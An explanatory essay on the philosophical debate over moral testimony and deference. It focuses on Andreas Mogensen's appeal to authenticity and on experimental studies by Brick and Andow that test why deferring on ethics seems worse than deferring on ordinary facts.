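# Andreas Mogensen on moral testimony and deferring to others on ethics

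## Why does it seem wrong to take someone's word on a moral question?

Moral testimony is someone's statement that an act or practice is right or wrong, good or bad, offered without the argument for it. Moral deference is believing such a statement because a trusted source makes it, without knowing the reasons for it. People rely on testimony for most of what they know about chemistry, geography and the distant past, and few worry about it, but many find it odd to rely on testimony for moral beliefs. Philosophers have written a good deal about why over the past two decades or so.

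In "Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity" (online 2015, print 2017), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen traces the unease to the ideal of being true to oneself. He doubts that this ideal deserves the weight people give it.

### Three cases

Much of the debate relies on a few examples, and Brick (2024) quotes three of them together in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Alison Hills described Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently noticed that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, Eleanor talks to a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor accepts it.

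The boxing match example comes from Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*. A man on holiday has tickets for the boxing but doesn't know where the stadium is. He runs into a friend, who tells him the street, and he heads for it. She then asks what he is going to see, and when he tells her, she says it is morally wrong to watch boxing. He takes her word for that too and goes back to his hotel. Only his trust in her moral claim seems off, and a general worry about her reliability can't explain why, since he also trusted her directions.

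Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, replaces the friend with an imaginary app, Google Morals, that answers ethical questions the way a map app answers questions about routes. Someone unsure whether eating a steak is worth the animal's suffering can type in the question and get a verdict. Howell is happy to depend on his phone to get around New York, but he thinks something is wrong with depending on it for moral answers, even if everyone knows the app is reliable.

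The cases suggest that deferring to others on moral questions is wrong in a way that deferring to them on ordinary facts generally isn't. Nobody would object if Eleanor trusted her friend about how farms treat animals because the friend knew more about it. But the puzzle concerns what philosophers call pure moral deference, where the friend supplies the moral verdict itself. Fletcher points out that even a bare verdict can convey facts. Suppose two people agree that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and one of them is an expert on animal pain. When the expert says that eating fish is wrong, the other can infer that fish feel pain and reach the moral conclusion on her own, which seems harmless.

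It is also easy to confuse whether moral deference seems bad, whether it is bad, and what explains either. Fletcher says he chose the word "seems" deliberately when stating the problem, because deference might turn out to be fine. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, remarks that philosophers generally confuse the question of what grounds the unease with the question of what practice would be best. She credits Mogensen with separating the two and addressing only the first.

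### What pessimists and optimists disagree about

The philosopher Robert Hopkins named the two camps in this debate. Pessimists hold that moral deference is defective in a way that deference on ordinary facts is not. Optimists deny this, and often explain why moral deference merely seems defective. The labels don't always sort people cleanly. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, discusses Mogensen's explanation alongside the pessimist ones, while Brick counts him as an optimist. Both placements make sense, because someone can explain the unease in a pessimist's terms and still think that people would do well to overcome it.

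Hardly any pessimists think that moral deference is always wrong. Young children have to defer to become moral agents, and Howell thinks that a sociopath should often defer too. Covaci quotes Mogensen's concession that deferring is acceptable "if we know that we're unable to resolve a difficult moral issue" and can reasonably expect others to do better. He adds that pessimists needn't even regard deference as typically inappropriate.

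So most pessimists settle for a pro tanto fault, one that counts against deferring but that other considerations can outweigh. Howell calls deference "sub-optimal" so long as it would have been better to get the same knowledge without it. That could remain true even if the risk of doing something seriously wrong almost always made deferring the better choice overall. Fileva prefers to talk of a presumption against deference, which holds until someone gives a reason to defer in the case at hand. Either way, an optimist can't refute the pessimist just by citing cases where people ought to defer, such as the high-stakes ones that David Enoch uses to defend moral deference.

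### Is there anything to explain?

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, rejects the asymmetry, arguing that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. One of her examples, as Covaci reports it, is Anna, a journalist about to leave for a conflict zone, who can't decide what to tell her family. The truth would terrify them, and evasion feels like lying. Unable to settle the question herself, Anna asks a friend whose judgement she trusts, and nothing about this seems fishy.

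Where deference does look bad, Sliwa blames something other than the deference itself. Hills had described a man who wants to kill someone and holds back only because his rabbi has told him that it would be wrong. The case is disturbing, but on Sliwa's view that is because the man needed to be told.

Covaci treats Mogensen's own example the same way. Danielle hears about a demonstration against Israel's war in Gaza. She knows the causes of the war and that bombs are killing civilians, but is unsure whether the war is just. Without trying to think it through, she asks a reliable friend, joins the protest, and tells a journalist that she knows the war is wrong because her friend told her so. If Danielle is lazy, her laziness may be what bothers us. But if she has a poor record on such questions and badly wants to get this one right, most of the unease goes away.

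This is a serious challenge to the examples, though perhaps not to the asymmetry. Fileva replies that people let others do their non-moral reasoning for trivial reasons, and nobody minds. A diner who could easily work out the tip might let a friend do it, but someone who treated the justice of a war that way would seem to have neglected a duty. If so, calling Danielle lazy doesn't solve the puzzle, because the same laziness about a tip is no fault. People are still expected to at least try to answer moral questions for themselves, and Danielle, unlike Anna, doesn't try.

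Covaci thinks the problem lies in repeated deference rather than in one-off cases. She describes John, who is considerate, cares about doing right and isn't lazy, but who keeps needing other people to tell him which considerations matter or how to weigh them. The pattern seems bad to her even though no single occasion does, but she admits that not everyone will share that reaction. Still, her proposal makes the complaint look more like Howell's, since people who worry about Google Morals presumably worry about someone who uses it all the time.

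### Knowledge

The most direct explanation would be that testimony can't give anyone moral knowledge. One argument for this is that there is no moral knowledge to pass on, because moral judgements express feelings and aren't true or false. Fletcher notes that most contemporary philosophers who take moral judgements to be desire-like states still allow for moral knowledge.

A less drastic version is that some people know more about ethics than others, but we can't tell who they are. To check an adviser's record on moral questions, we would already need the answers. Howell objects that outsiders can't check a leading physicist's record either, yet they still believe what physicists tell them. He also imagines a man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. The man should go with his old belief. But if he had lost his values instead and found out that he once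 thought abortion wrong, it would seem odd for him to adopt that view just because he used to hold it, even though he has no reason to think his former self was lying to him.

McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, attacks the idea more generally. She defends what she calls the No Difference Thesis, on which moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they pass on warrant, the standing a belief needs to count as knowledge. Her main argument is that all the major theories of testimony support the thesis, both those that require a hearer to have independent grounds for trusting the speaker and those that allow testimony to justify belief by itself.

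Ordinary people may see it differently. James Andow, whose experiment Brick summarises, found that people are less ready to call a moral belief knowledge when it rests on testimony than when it rests on first-hand experience. He found no such gap for descriptive beliefs. There was some evidence that the gap arises because people think disagreement and deception are more common in moral matters. So doubts about knowledge probably contribute to the unease, but they can't fully explain it, because Howell's app is stipulated to be reliable and living by it still seems bad.

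### Understanding

Hills accepts that Eleanor may come to know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why it is wrong. For Hills, this understanding consists of a set of abilities, which Howell quotes. Someone who has it can follow an explanation of the claim and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the right reasons for the conclusion, and do both in similar but not identical cases. Eleanor doesn't gain these abilities just by taking a friend's word.

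Hills argues that understanding matters so much in ethics because it is essential to morally worthy action, which means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. If eating meat is wrong, Eleanor does the right thing by skipping the steak. But she skips it because her friend told her to, and what makes eating meat wrong has nothing to do with her friend.

This explanation is the most developed and the most criticized. Covaci tests the link between understanding and moral worth with an example of four women who each give away a quarter of their income. Aida understands why she should. Belinda's friend has told her that she should and why, and Belinda wants to do right but doesn't see how the reason supports the conclusion. Cecilia is showing off to her colleagues, and Doris thought she was entering a raffle. If moral worth requires understanding, Belinda's gift has no more of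 it than Cecilia's or Doris's, which is hard to believe. Hills could weaken her claim and say that only the higher degrees of moral worth require understanding. Covaci finds that true but uninformative. She seems too harsh here, since an explanation of a widespread reaction doesn't have to be surprising.

Covaci lists Mogensen among the critics of this account, and Fileva reports two of his points. One is that testimony might supply understanding, because a witness can share her reasons and the hearer can take those on trust too. Fileva isn't persuaded, because she thinks that once the hearer understands the reasons, the belief rests on them and no longer on the testimony.

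Mogensen's stronger objection, which Fileva shares, is that people often make moral judgements on intuition, without understanding why they are true. Most have firm views about when it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley onto one person to save five, but philosophers have struggled for decades to explain what separates the permissible cases from the rest. Few conclude that everyone should therefore suspend judgement. If the problem with Eleanor were that she lacks an explanation, it should be just as much of a problem for someone who relies on intuition.

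### Virtue and feeling

Howell agrees that understanding leaves something out, and invents two characters to show it. Ursula reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it, but is hopeless at giving reasons. Urkel has mastered moral theory and can justify anything at length, but he has no moral intuitions, so he gets his starting points from Google Morals. Urkel does better than Ursula on Hills's list, but she seems the better person.

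On Howell's account, Ursula has virtue, a settled disposition to act, feel and believe in ways that fit together. A belief formed by deference doesn't come from that disposition. Sometimes the need to defer shows that a person already lacked a virtue, as it would in someone who had to ask whether suffering is bad. Deference can also leave a person with a belief that is disconnected from her feelings, motives and other convictions. She may learn from the app that she ought to give, and do so, but resent every penny. Howell says the flaw lies in the agent, since deferring may well have been the right thing to do.

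Covaci, who counts Mogensen among the critics of this account too, replies that if deference only reveals a flaw that was already there, deference isn't the problem, just as a terrible cake is the baker's fault and not a fault in baking. She also doubts that deferred beliefs stay isolated outside made-up characters like Urkel. People who care enough to ask will usually try to fit the answer with their other beliefs, and plenty of people reason their way to a moral conclusion but feel no urge to act on it. Fileva's objection is simpler and probably stronger, because it works even if Howell is right about isolation. A belief based on an unexplained gut feeling also falls short of what a fully virtuous person would have, yet we don't call it inappropriate to hold one.

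Moral judgements normally come with feelings such as anger, guilt and resentment, and Fletcher argues that these are at least very difficult to form on someone's word alone. A person told only that Colin is admirable may believe it, but she won't admire him, because she doesn't know what there is to admire. Similarly, if someone has thought carefully about the death penalty and sees nothing wrong with it, but defers to a friend who says it is wrong, he now believes that blame is called for but probably feels none.

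An attraction of this idea is that it also applies outside ethics. "This painting is beautiful. Ruth told me" sounds as peculiar as the corresponding remark about boxing, though moral worth isn't at stake. But it seems normal to learn from Ruth that the Spanish word *soñoliento* means sleepy. The idea explains this difference because beauty and wrongness both call for a response that testimony has trouble producing, while the meaning of a word doesn't.

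Fileva objects to a similar suggestion of Enoch's with the example of someone who hears of a calamity in a distant country and judges, for good reasons, that it is terrible, but feels little. The judgement seems sound. Fletcher observes in a note that the same mismatch occurs in people who argue themselves into thinking that eating meat is wrong but can't bring themselves to blame anyone for it. He could say that deference makes the mismatch more likely. But these people don't seem odd in the way that Eleanor does, as they should if the missing feeling were the source of the oddness.

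Fileva finds a pattern in the objections to these last three accounts. People may judge coldly from reasons, or warmly from a hunch they can't defend, as long as the reasons or the hunch are their own. Borrowing someone else's causes the unease. She explains this by saying that Western societies expect every adult to help work out what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. Mogensen instead argues that borrowing weakens the borrower's claim to be living as herself.

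## How does authenticity explain the unease, and do people's judgements fit?

Mogensen relies on the ideal of authenticity, which most people know from slogans like "be true to yourself". In a passage that Covaci quotes, he describes it as a "harmony between the inner and outer facets of a person". Someone is authentic if what she does expresses what she really believes, feels and cares about. He thinks that people in our culture are attached to this ideal and feel bound by it, and that "we are defined by our values and ideals".

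If our values make us who we are, then living authentically means acting on our own values. A person who acts on a moral belief she got from an expert is expressing the expert's values instead, and this bothers us because we prize authenticity. It bothers us when Fletcher's holidaymaker goes back to his hotel because his friend disapproves of boxing, but not when he takes her word for where the stadium is, since nobody thinks that his beliefs about street addresses make him who he is.

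The authenticity explanation also fits the pattern that Fileva noticed. People's hunches about runaway trolleys are their own even when they can't defend them. Judgements reached by argument without feeling fit less well, because someone who acts on them isn't in perfect harmony with herself either, though she did reach the conclusion on her own.

Mogensen seems to limit his claim to people who could have worked out the answer for themselves. He doesn't define authenticity precisely, and Brick quotes him as relying instead on our intuitive sense of it, expressed in "familiar platitudes and metaphors". This is reasonable if the aim is to explain a common reaction, which presumably comes from the common idea of authenticity and not from a philosopher's definition. But it makes the explanation harder to test, because it's often unclear whether a given case of deference counts as inauthentic.

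### Do people think their morals define them?

Mogensen draws on experiments from Strohminger and Nichols's (2014) *The essential moral self* to support the claim that our values define us. In one of them, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant. Some read that his mind was unchanged afterwards, and others that he had lost his memories of his life, his desires, his conscience or his ability to recognise objects. They rated whether the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

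In another experiment, 209 Americans imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. The average rating was 61% for moral traits such as empathy and criminality, 52% for personality traits such as shyness, and 39% for memories. The finding seems to hold up, as Lee and Feldman (2025) mention a recent successful replication in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*.

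But Eleanor changed her mind about meat; she didn't lose her conscience. In *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) asked 103 adults how much they would change if a pill altered just one of their beliefs, memories or preferences. On a 100-point scale, the average was 41 for widely shared moral beliefs, such as whether murder is wrong, and 35 for controversial ones, such as whether abortion is wrong. It was about 36 for memories and 28 for preferences, such as a favourite colour. Heiphetz and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that people see moral beliefs in general as central to identity.

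That is awkward for Mogensen, because the standard examples of suspicious deference are about contested questions like eating meat, boxing or the justice of a war. He could reply that he needs to compare moral beliefs with beliefs about ordinary facts. Heiphetz and colleagues didn't ask how much people would change if they came to believe the stadium was on a different street, but the answer would presumably be close to zero. A contested belief may also depend on deeper values, so someone who takes it on trust that eating meat is wrong may also be accepting a view of how much animals matter.

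These experiments also don't test Mogensen's explanation directly, because participants judged how far someone would still be the same person after a change, whereas authenticity is about whether a person lives in line with who she is. A man could remain the same person all his life without ever being true to himself. So the experiments support the premise that people see morality as central to the self, but they don't show that borrowing a moral belief seems like a betrayal of the self.

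Morality may not be the only thing that defines people. *The Aesthetic Self* describes experiments in which changes in a person's taste in music or art affected perceived identity in a similar way to moral changes, when each participant considered only one change. Earlier studies had found taste to be less central than morality. If the newer result is right, it probably helps Mogensen, since taking Ruth's word that a painting is beautiful also seems odd. Authenticity could then explain the unease about deferring to others on both ethics and beauty.

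### Can someone defer and still be true to herself?

Covaci objects that deference and authenticity are often compatible. A person may ask for advice because she badly wants to do the right thing and knows that others see the matter more clearly. Asking then expresses something she cares about deeply. She can be open about having got the answer from someone else. She can also pick an adviser who shares her values, or one who helps her decide by applying them. Covaci thinks deference still seems problematic in these cases, so the unease must come from somewhere else.

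The appeal to a sincere wish to do right is the weaker part of this objection. Almost everyone has that wish, so it does little to distinguish one person from another. If a man who cares about looking good lets a stylist choose all his clothes, his wish to look good is genuine, but the clothes still express the stylist's taste. Mogensen could similarly say that Eleanor's wish to be good is her own, but her idea of what being good involves now comes from her friend.

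An adviser who shares Eleanor's values is harder for the authenticity explanation to handle. If he starts from what she already cares about and only works out what it implies, his answer arguably does express her. Mogensen's best reply is probably to accept this and say that such deference should seem less odd. That is plausible, since asking an old friend "what would I think about this if I had the time?" sounds more normal than typing the question into Google Morals. Covaci's intuition is that the unease remains. The experiments so far can't settle the matter because none has varied how close the adviser's values are to Eleanor's.

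### Brick's experiments

Brick tested whether ordinary people react as Mogensen supposes. She calls his claim the Authenticity Hypothesis. For her first study she recruited 451 US residents online and gave each of them one of two versions of Eleanor's story. In both versions, a reliable friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and she becomes a vegetarian. In one she simply believes her friend, and in the other she thinks it through and comes to agree. Participants then rated how they felt about Eleanor and whether she was "being true to herself", both on five-point scales.

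People rated the Eleanor who deferred as less true to herself than the one who thought it through (2.50 against 3.82). They also felt cooler towards the one who deferred (2.86 against 3.60). Both differences are large by the standards of psychology.

Brick then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the cooler feeling was due to Eleanor seeming less true to herself. Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, explains the method with a made-up example. Suppose people who study philosophy die younger, and a researcher suspects this is because they sit more. The researcher can estimate how much more they sit than other people, and how closely sitting is linked to early death among people who have studied the same amount of philosophy. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the link between studying philosophy and early death that sitting accounts for.

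In Brick's study, deferring replaces philosophy, the "true to herself" rating replaces sitting, and feelings about Eleanor replace early death. Brick adjusted for whether participants thought eating meat was wrong, since those who did were more likely to say Eleanor was being true to herself. After this adjustment, deferring lowered the authenticity rating by 1.30 points, and each point of authenticity went with feelings that were 0.41 points warmer. Multiplying these gives 0.53, about three quarters of the total 0.72-point drop in warmth towards her.

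This doesn't explain why moral deference seems worse than other deference. So Brick ran a second study with about 900 people, in which half of the stories were about cooking. In these, Eleanor realises that she doesn't know how to cook meat well, and her friend tells her that it cooks best on a searing pan. She either believes this or looks into it herself. This time the scales ran from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

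| What Eleanor does | True to herself | Feelings about her |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks for herself about eating meat | 5.09 | 4.81 |
| Defers about eating meat | 3.59 | 4.11 |
| Looks into cooking herself | 5.60 | 4.94 |
| Defers about cooking | 4.85 | 4.94 |

As Mogensen would expect, the Eleanor who deferred on the moral question seemed much less true to herself than the one who deferred about cooking. But deference doesn't explain the whole gap. Even when she thought for herself, Eleanor scored about half a point lower in the moral story, perhaps because she gives up something she has always enjoyed. It is fairer to compare how much deferring lowered her score in each story, which was 1.50 points on the moral question and 0.75 on cooking.

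The cooking result is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, that people mind any loss of authenticity. In the moral stories of this second study, each extra point of authenticity went with feelings about a third of a point warmer. If the same had been true of cooking, feelings toward Eleanor should have been about a quarter of a point cooler when she deferred, but they were no cooler. Brick suggests that deferring about cooking makes a person less authentic but not inauthentic, since the average authenticity rating stayed above the neutral point. Mogensen could also say that people don't much care about authenticity in cooking, because cooking methods aren't part of who they are.

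In a further mediation analysis by Brick, which compared moral deference directly with cooking deference, authenticity accounted for most of the difference in feelings. This estimate deserves less weight than the others, because the adjustment for participants' own opinions combined answers to a question about whether eating meat is wrong with answers to one about searing pans.

### How much do the ratings show?

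Brick varied whether Eleanor deferred, but she only measured how authentic Eleanor seemed. People may have said that Eleanor wasn't being true to herself because they disliked how she behaved. Independent evidence suggests that judgements about the true self work partly like this. In a replication with 803 Americans, Lee and Feldman found that people saw changes for the better as more reflective of someone's true self than changes for the worse. Participants also tended to see the true self in changes that matched their own political views.

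Brick's adjustment for views on eating meat doesn't rule this out, because someone can approve of vegetarianism and still dislike how Eleanor came to accept it. However, the cooking stories suggest that the authenticity ratings don't measure *only* liking. Participants thought Eleanor was less true to herself when she deferred about cooking, but liked her just as much. The best way to test this would be to vary authenticity directly, for example by telling some participants that the friend's verdict fits what Eleanor has always cared about.

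Only the moral deference story says that Eleanor asks her friend "rather than thinking further". Part of the difference in people's judgements of that story and the cooking one may therefore come from Eleanor seeming lazy or evasive about the moral question. Covaci raised the same worry about Danielle and the war in Gaza. Using the phrase in both stories or in neither would easily have avoided the problem.

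Eating meat is also the only moral topic that Brick tested. She acknowledges this and notes that the example is one of the best known in the literature, so we may at least learn from her results about the intuitions behind the academic debate. That seems fair, but people might react differently to deference about a war, or about what to tell one's family before leaving for a conflict zone.

It is also unclear how much unease there was to explain. Feelings about the Eleanor who deferred on the moral question averaged 4.11 in the second study, slightly above neutral, and were slightly below neutral in the first. People thought better of her when she reasoned for herself, but they hardly condemned her for deferring. Philosophers who find something wrong with Google Morals may have a stronger reaction, or a different one, since Brick asked how people felt about Eleanor and not whether there was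 anything wrong with deferring.

Finally, participants may not have meant the same thing as Mogensen by "true to herself". Brick considers whether they suspected Eleanor of being a poser, someone who passes off other people's judgements as her own or cares more about their opinions than about her own values. Nothing in the story suggests that Eleanor hides where her belief came from. If people suspected this anyway, they should give much better ratings to someone who openly said "I'm trusting my friend on this", though on Mogensen's account she would still be acting on borrowed values.

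### Disagreement and deception

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Andow looked instead at perceived disagreement and deception. He asked each of 301 people about one of three things: whether an action is immoral, whether a painting is large, or whether a painting is beautiful. They rated whether it would be legitimate to form an opinion solely on a friend's word, and whether they would then know the answer. They answered the same two questions about relying on first-hand experience, and rated how often people disagree, lie or pretend to have expertise about such things.

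On a scale from −100 to 100, ratings of knowledge based on a friend's word averaged 47 for the size of a painting but −22 for the immorality of an action. The ratings for the two did not differ significantly when the knowledge came from first-hand experience. Legitimacy ratings were also lower for moral testimony, at −32 against −1. But people rated moral opinions as somewhat less legitimate even when they came from first-hand experience, so the legitimacy gap isn't clearly due to testimony.

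In Andow's mediation analyses, perceived disagreement accounted for about 36% of the legitimacy gap and perceived deception for about 35%, though the two overlap and can't be added together. Neither accounted for a reliable share of the knowledge gap, which seems more specific to testimony. Like Brick, he measured these perceptions and didn't vary them, so his results also leave unclear what causes what. He mentions Mogensen's idea among the explanations he didn't test.

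The two explanations could both be right, since Andow asked whether a belief is legitimate and Brick asked about feelings towards a person. They could also be connected. Brick suggests that people may think a belief is illegitimate because they suspect its holder is being inauthentic. Deferring may also seem more inauthentic on questions where people expect disagreement and deception.

Brick doubts that disagreement fully explains the unease, because people also disagree about how to cook meat and her participants didn't mind Eleanor deferring about that. This is fairly weak evidence, since people surely disagree more about whether to eat meat, and Brick didn't measure how much disagreement her participants perceived. Her stories give a better reason to doubt that deception fully explains it. Andow's participants read only that "a friend" had told them something, but Brick's read that Eleanor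 knew her friend to be "normally trustworthy and reliable", and they still felt less warmly towards Eleanor for taking the friend's word. Disagreement is harder to rule out, because even an honest and usually reliable friend could be wrong about meat.

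## Is authenticity a good reason not to defer to someone who knows better?

People may dislike moral deference because they value authenticity, but that doesn't show that they are right to value it. The "uncertain value" in Mogensen's title refers to this doubt, and according to Covaci, Mogensen leaves open whether people should value authenticity. Knutzen makes a similar point in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* about the ideal of thinking for oneself. Even if an ideal explains our aversion to deference, that isn't enough to justify the aversion, because the ideal may not survive scrutiny.

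His position is therefore easiest to read as a conditional. If being true to oneself matters as much as people in our culture assume, then anyone who can work out a moral question for herself has a pro tanto reason to do so. This explains how Covaci can count him among the pessimists, for accepting the conditional, while Brick counts him among the optimists, for doubting that authenticity matters that much. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, reads him much as Brick does, as a sceptic about both authenticity and pessimism.

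### Is there a true self?

In *Is identity illusory?*, Mogensen (2020) develops these doubts into an error theory, a view that a familiar way of thinking rests on a mistake. Most people think that some of their traits make them who they are and that others are incidental. A woman might see her compassion as part of who she is, but not her taste for strong coffee. Mogensen argues that nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a trait central, and that we shouldn't expect one. He concludes that nothing in reality corresponds to the distinction.

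He says the theory affects debates about moral testimony, biomedical enhancement, blame and responsibility, and constructivist theories of what morality is. In the enhancement debate, the philosopher Carl Elliott worries that healthy people who take psychiatric drugs to become less shy or more confident are running away from who they really are. David DeGrazia replies that a person's attitudes help determine her identity, so someone who wholeheartedly wants to change isn't being inauthentic.

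People could have the same argument about Eleanor, who gives up meat on a friend's word. She is acting against herself if the values she grew up with make her who she is, but she is being authentic if her identity depends on what she wholeheartedly endorses and she wholeheartedly endorses following her friend. On Mogensen's theory, neither answer is right because there is no fact about which of Eleanor's traits make up her true self.

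Mogensen defines authenticity, roughly, as living in a way that expresses one's most central traits. If no traits are central, nobody can succeed or fail at this. Eleanor then loses no authenticity by taking her friend's word, and the unease is a response to an imaginary loss. Brick reports that Mogensen thinks his explanation helps to vindicate optimism for this reason.

The lack of a good account of central traits may be weaker evidence against a true self than it looks. Someone who believes in a true self could use Mogensen's point about runaway trolleys against him and keep judging some traits to be central, even if they can't explain why. Mogensen would need to show that this case is different, perhaps because the best attempts at an account fail in ways that suggest no traits are central.

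The error theory is also not enough to justify optimism, since moral deference could be defective for reasons that have nothing to do with the self. Knutzen suggests, for example, that people owe each other justifications for what they do, and "Sam told me" is a disappointing answer to someone who asks why eating meat is wrong. Knutzen also suggests that a society is more likely to notice its moral mistakes if many people think separately, because errors spread quickly among people who copy each other.

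But Knutzen's reasons mostly count against deferring permanently, which leaves plenty of room to defer now and think the question through later. He thinks how someone first gets a moral belief matters much less than why they keep it. If a friend tells someone that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, and twenty years later the friend's word is still their only reason for believing it, that seems disappointing. It wouldn't be disappointing if the belief were about the foxes' mating habits.

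### Could authenticity matter without a true self?

One could try to keep the ideal of authenticity without the idea of a true self. The harmony Mogensen mentions earlier, between a person's inner and outer facets, doesn't obviously require some traits to be more central than others. A man who preaches vegetarianism and eats steak in private lacks this harmony whatever his true self is like. The problem is that Eleanor has it, since she sincerely believes what her friend told her and acts on it.

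Fritz suspects that this problem is general, and that there may be no notion of authenticity that is both valuable and incompatible with deference. For example, one might call a belief authentic if it seems true to the person who holds it. But Fritz imagines someone who finds every moral claim his pastor makes immediately obvious. All his moral beliefs would be authentic in this sense, yet his way of forming them would be just as troubling as ordinary deference.

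Another option is to define authenticity by what a person cares about most strongly. This fits the examples better, because someone who gives up meat out of concern for animals is acting on something she cares about, while Eleanor is acting on her friend's verdict. But it is hard to see why the strength of a concern should make it good to act on, since some people care very strongly about things they would do better to ignore.

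Brick considers two other things people might mean by authenticity. One is standing apart from "the herd", which the philosopher Charles Guignon says people once thought authenticity required. Eleanor fails at this because she ends up with the same opinion as her friend. Brick finds it hard to see why we should want people to differ in their moral beliefs, so she thinks this version would support Mogensen's doubts. Knutzen's point about copied errors is a reason to want people to think independently, but they could think independently and still all reach the same conclusion.

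Brick also doubts that the participants in her experiments had this idea in mind. People expect more disagreement about morality than about other things, so adopting a friend's moral view should set someone apart more than adopting a friend's cooking method. If participants had been thinking this way, they should have liked it more, but they liked it less. This argument is a little strained, since people don't usually see someone who copies a friend as standing out, however unusual the friend's opinion is.

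The other possibility is that being authentic means not being a poser. This ideal is easy to defend without assuming a true self, because posing is wrong for misleading people. But it doesn't support pessimism about deference as such. As Brick points out, people may suspect that deferrers are posing even if they aren't always.

In *Becoming authentic*, Mortimer (2025) defends authenticity by changing the account of the self. To have an authentic self, a person must have authentically exercised some control over who she became. But to do that, she must already have had an authentic self to express. Small children have no such self, so it seems that nobody could acquire one. Mortimer's solution to this paradox is that other people are literally part of the self, which is a "we" and not an "I". A child who relies on loving parents is therefore already expressing her self.

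Mortimer imagines a perfect chooser who always knows which option is best for a person and tells her through a hidden earpiece. He thinks that if she married or had a child just because the chooser told her to, she would not be fully engaged with her own life. But he thinks her decision can be authentic if she relies on trusted friends and lets their values guide how she weighs what they tell her, because those friends are part of who she is. He adds that a capable adult who relied on others as uncritically as a young child does would be less authentic.

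Mortimer's account explains why asking an old friend seems better than asking Google Morals, but it doesn't refute Mogensen, because Mortimer assumes that some people have authentic selves. He concedes in a footnote that a reader who shares Mogensen's scepticism will accept only the conditional conclusion that anyone who defends authenticity has to assume a social self.

The error theory also seems to apply to the social self. Mortimer's character Hana is trapped in an abusive marriage, and he says that the case worker who befriends her can be part of her self, while her husband's family probably can't. Mogensen could ask what makes the case worker part of Hana and the family not, just as he asks what makes some traits central. Mortimer appeals to trust, care and whether the relationship helps Hana to control her own life. These are good in a relationship, but it isn't clear why they should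 make one person part of another.

Even if Mortimer is right, pessimists gain little. Eleanor's friend may well be part of her social self, in which case her mistake, if she made one, was to accept her friend's answer without talking it over.

### The risk to other people

So far the question has been what Eleanor loses by deferring, but others may suffer if she gets a moral question wrong. In *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) bases his case for deferring on this risk to others. In an example that Fritz summarises, emotion easily sways Enoch's judgement about military action, while a colleague's judgement is more careful. They have often disagreed at first about particular operations, and over time Enoch has come round to the colleague's view.

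Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Enoch gets seven out of ten such questions right and his colleague gets nine. If Enoch keeps relying on his own judgement, he will be wrong three times as often as he would be if he deferred. The example rests on a principle stated in the abstract of *Moral Deference*, that people have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. It follows that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required, and even admirable. Knutzen, although a moderate pessimist, agrees that refusing to defer to someone better placed can be reckless.

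Anyone who treats authenticity as a reason not to defer faces a serious problem, because refusing to defer can put other people at risk. If a doctor knew that a colleague read scans more accurately, but ignored her because he wanted his diagnoses to be his own, we wouldn't admire him for it. His patients would bear the risk so that he could have whatever benefit there is in being true to himself.

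Enoch grants that deference seems fishy. He thinks good people respond directly to what makes an act bad, such as the suffering it causes, and not just to the thought that it is wrong. People who defer often have only that thought to respond to. So he can say that something is missing when a person defers and still insist that she should.

His argument supports acting on the expert's verdict more clearly than it supports believing it. Eleanor could stop eating meat as a precaution while remaining unsure whether eating it is wrong. That would protect the animals just as well, and it wouldn't be moral deference in the strict sense. But people who find it odd to leave a boxing match on a friend's word would probably find Eleanor's choice odd too, so the distinction doesn't help the pessimist much.

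### Authenticity in close relationships

Skarsaune (2016), in *Moral Deference and Authentic Interaction*, accepts that a person's autonomy or understanding can't justify exposing others to a greater risk of wrongful treatment. But he thinks other people sometimes want us to take that risk. When people act on their own moral judgement, they show what they think and value, which lets others get to know and engage with them.

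Covaci asks readers to imagine a city where everyone follows a highly reliable Google Morals in all their dealings with each other. People there are always treated fairly, but Covaci thinks they would still feel that something was missing. If a friend apologises only because the app told her to, the apology reveals little about how she sees what she did.

Skarsaune concludes that we should act authentically towards others when we would want them to do the same towards us, even at a greater risk of being wronged. Covaci reports that this requires a close relationship and low or moderate stakes. He thinks people would prefer us to defer when we are strangers to them and the stakes are high. He has no general answer for close relationships with high stakes, or for strangers with low stakes, because he finds that intuitions differ.

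This is the best case for authenticity as a reason not to defer, because the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit. It also seems to hold even if Mogensen's error theory is right. A friend who wants to know what you think can find out even if none of your opinions is more central to you than the rest.

But it applies to few of the examples that started the debate. When Eleanor decides whether to eat meat, the animals bear the risk, and they gain nothing from knowing her better. The same is true of the civilians in Danielle's war. Sliwa's journalist, Anna, comes much closer to meeting Skarsaune's conditions, since she is deciding what to tell her own family about a dangerous trip. Yet asking a friend seems most natural in her case. So Skarsaune may have found a real drawback of deference, but it probably isn't what bothers people about Eleanor.

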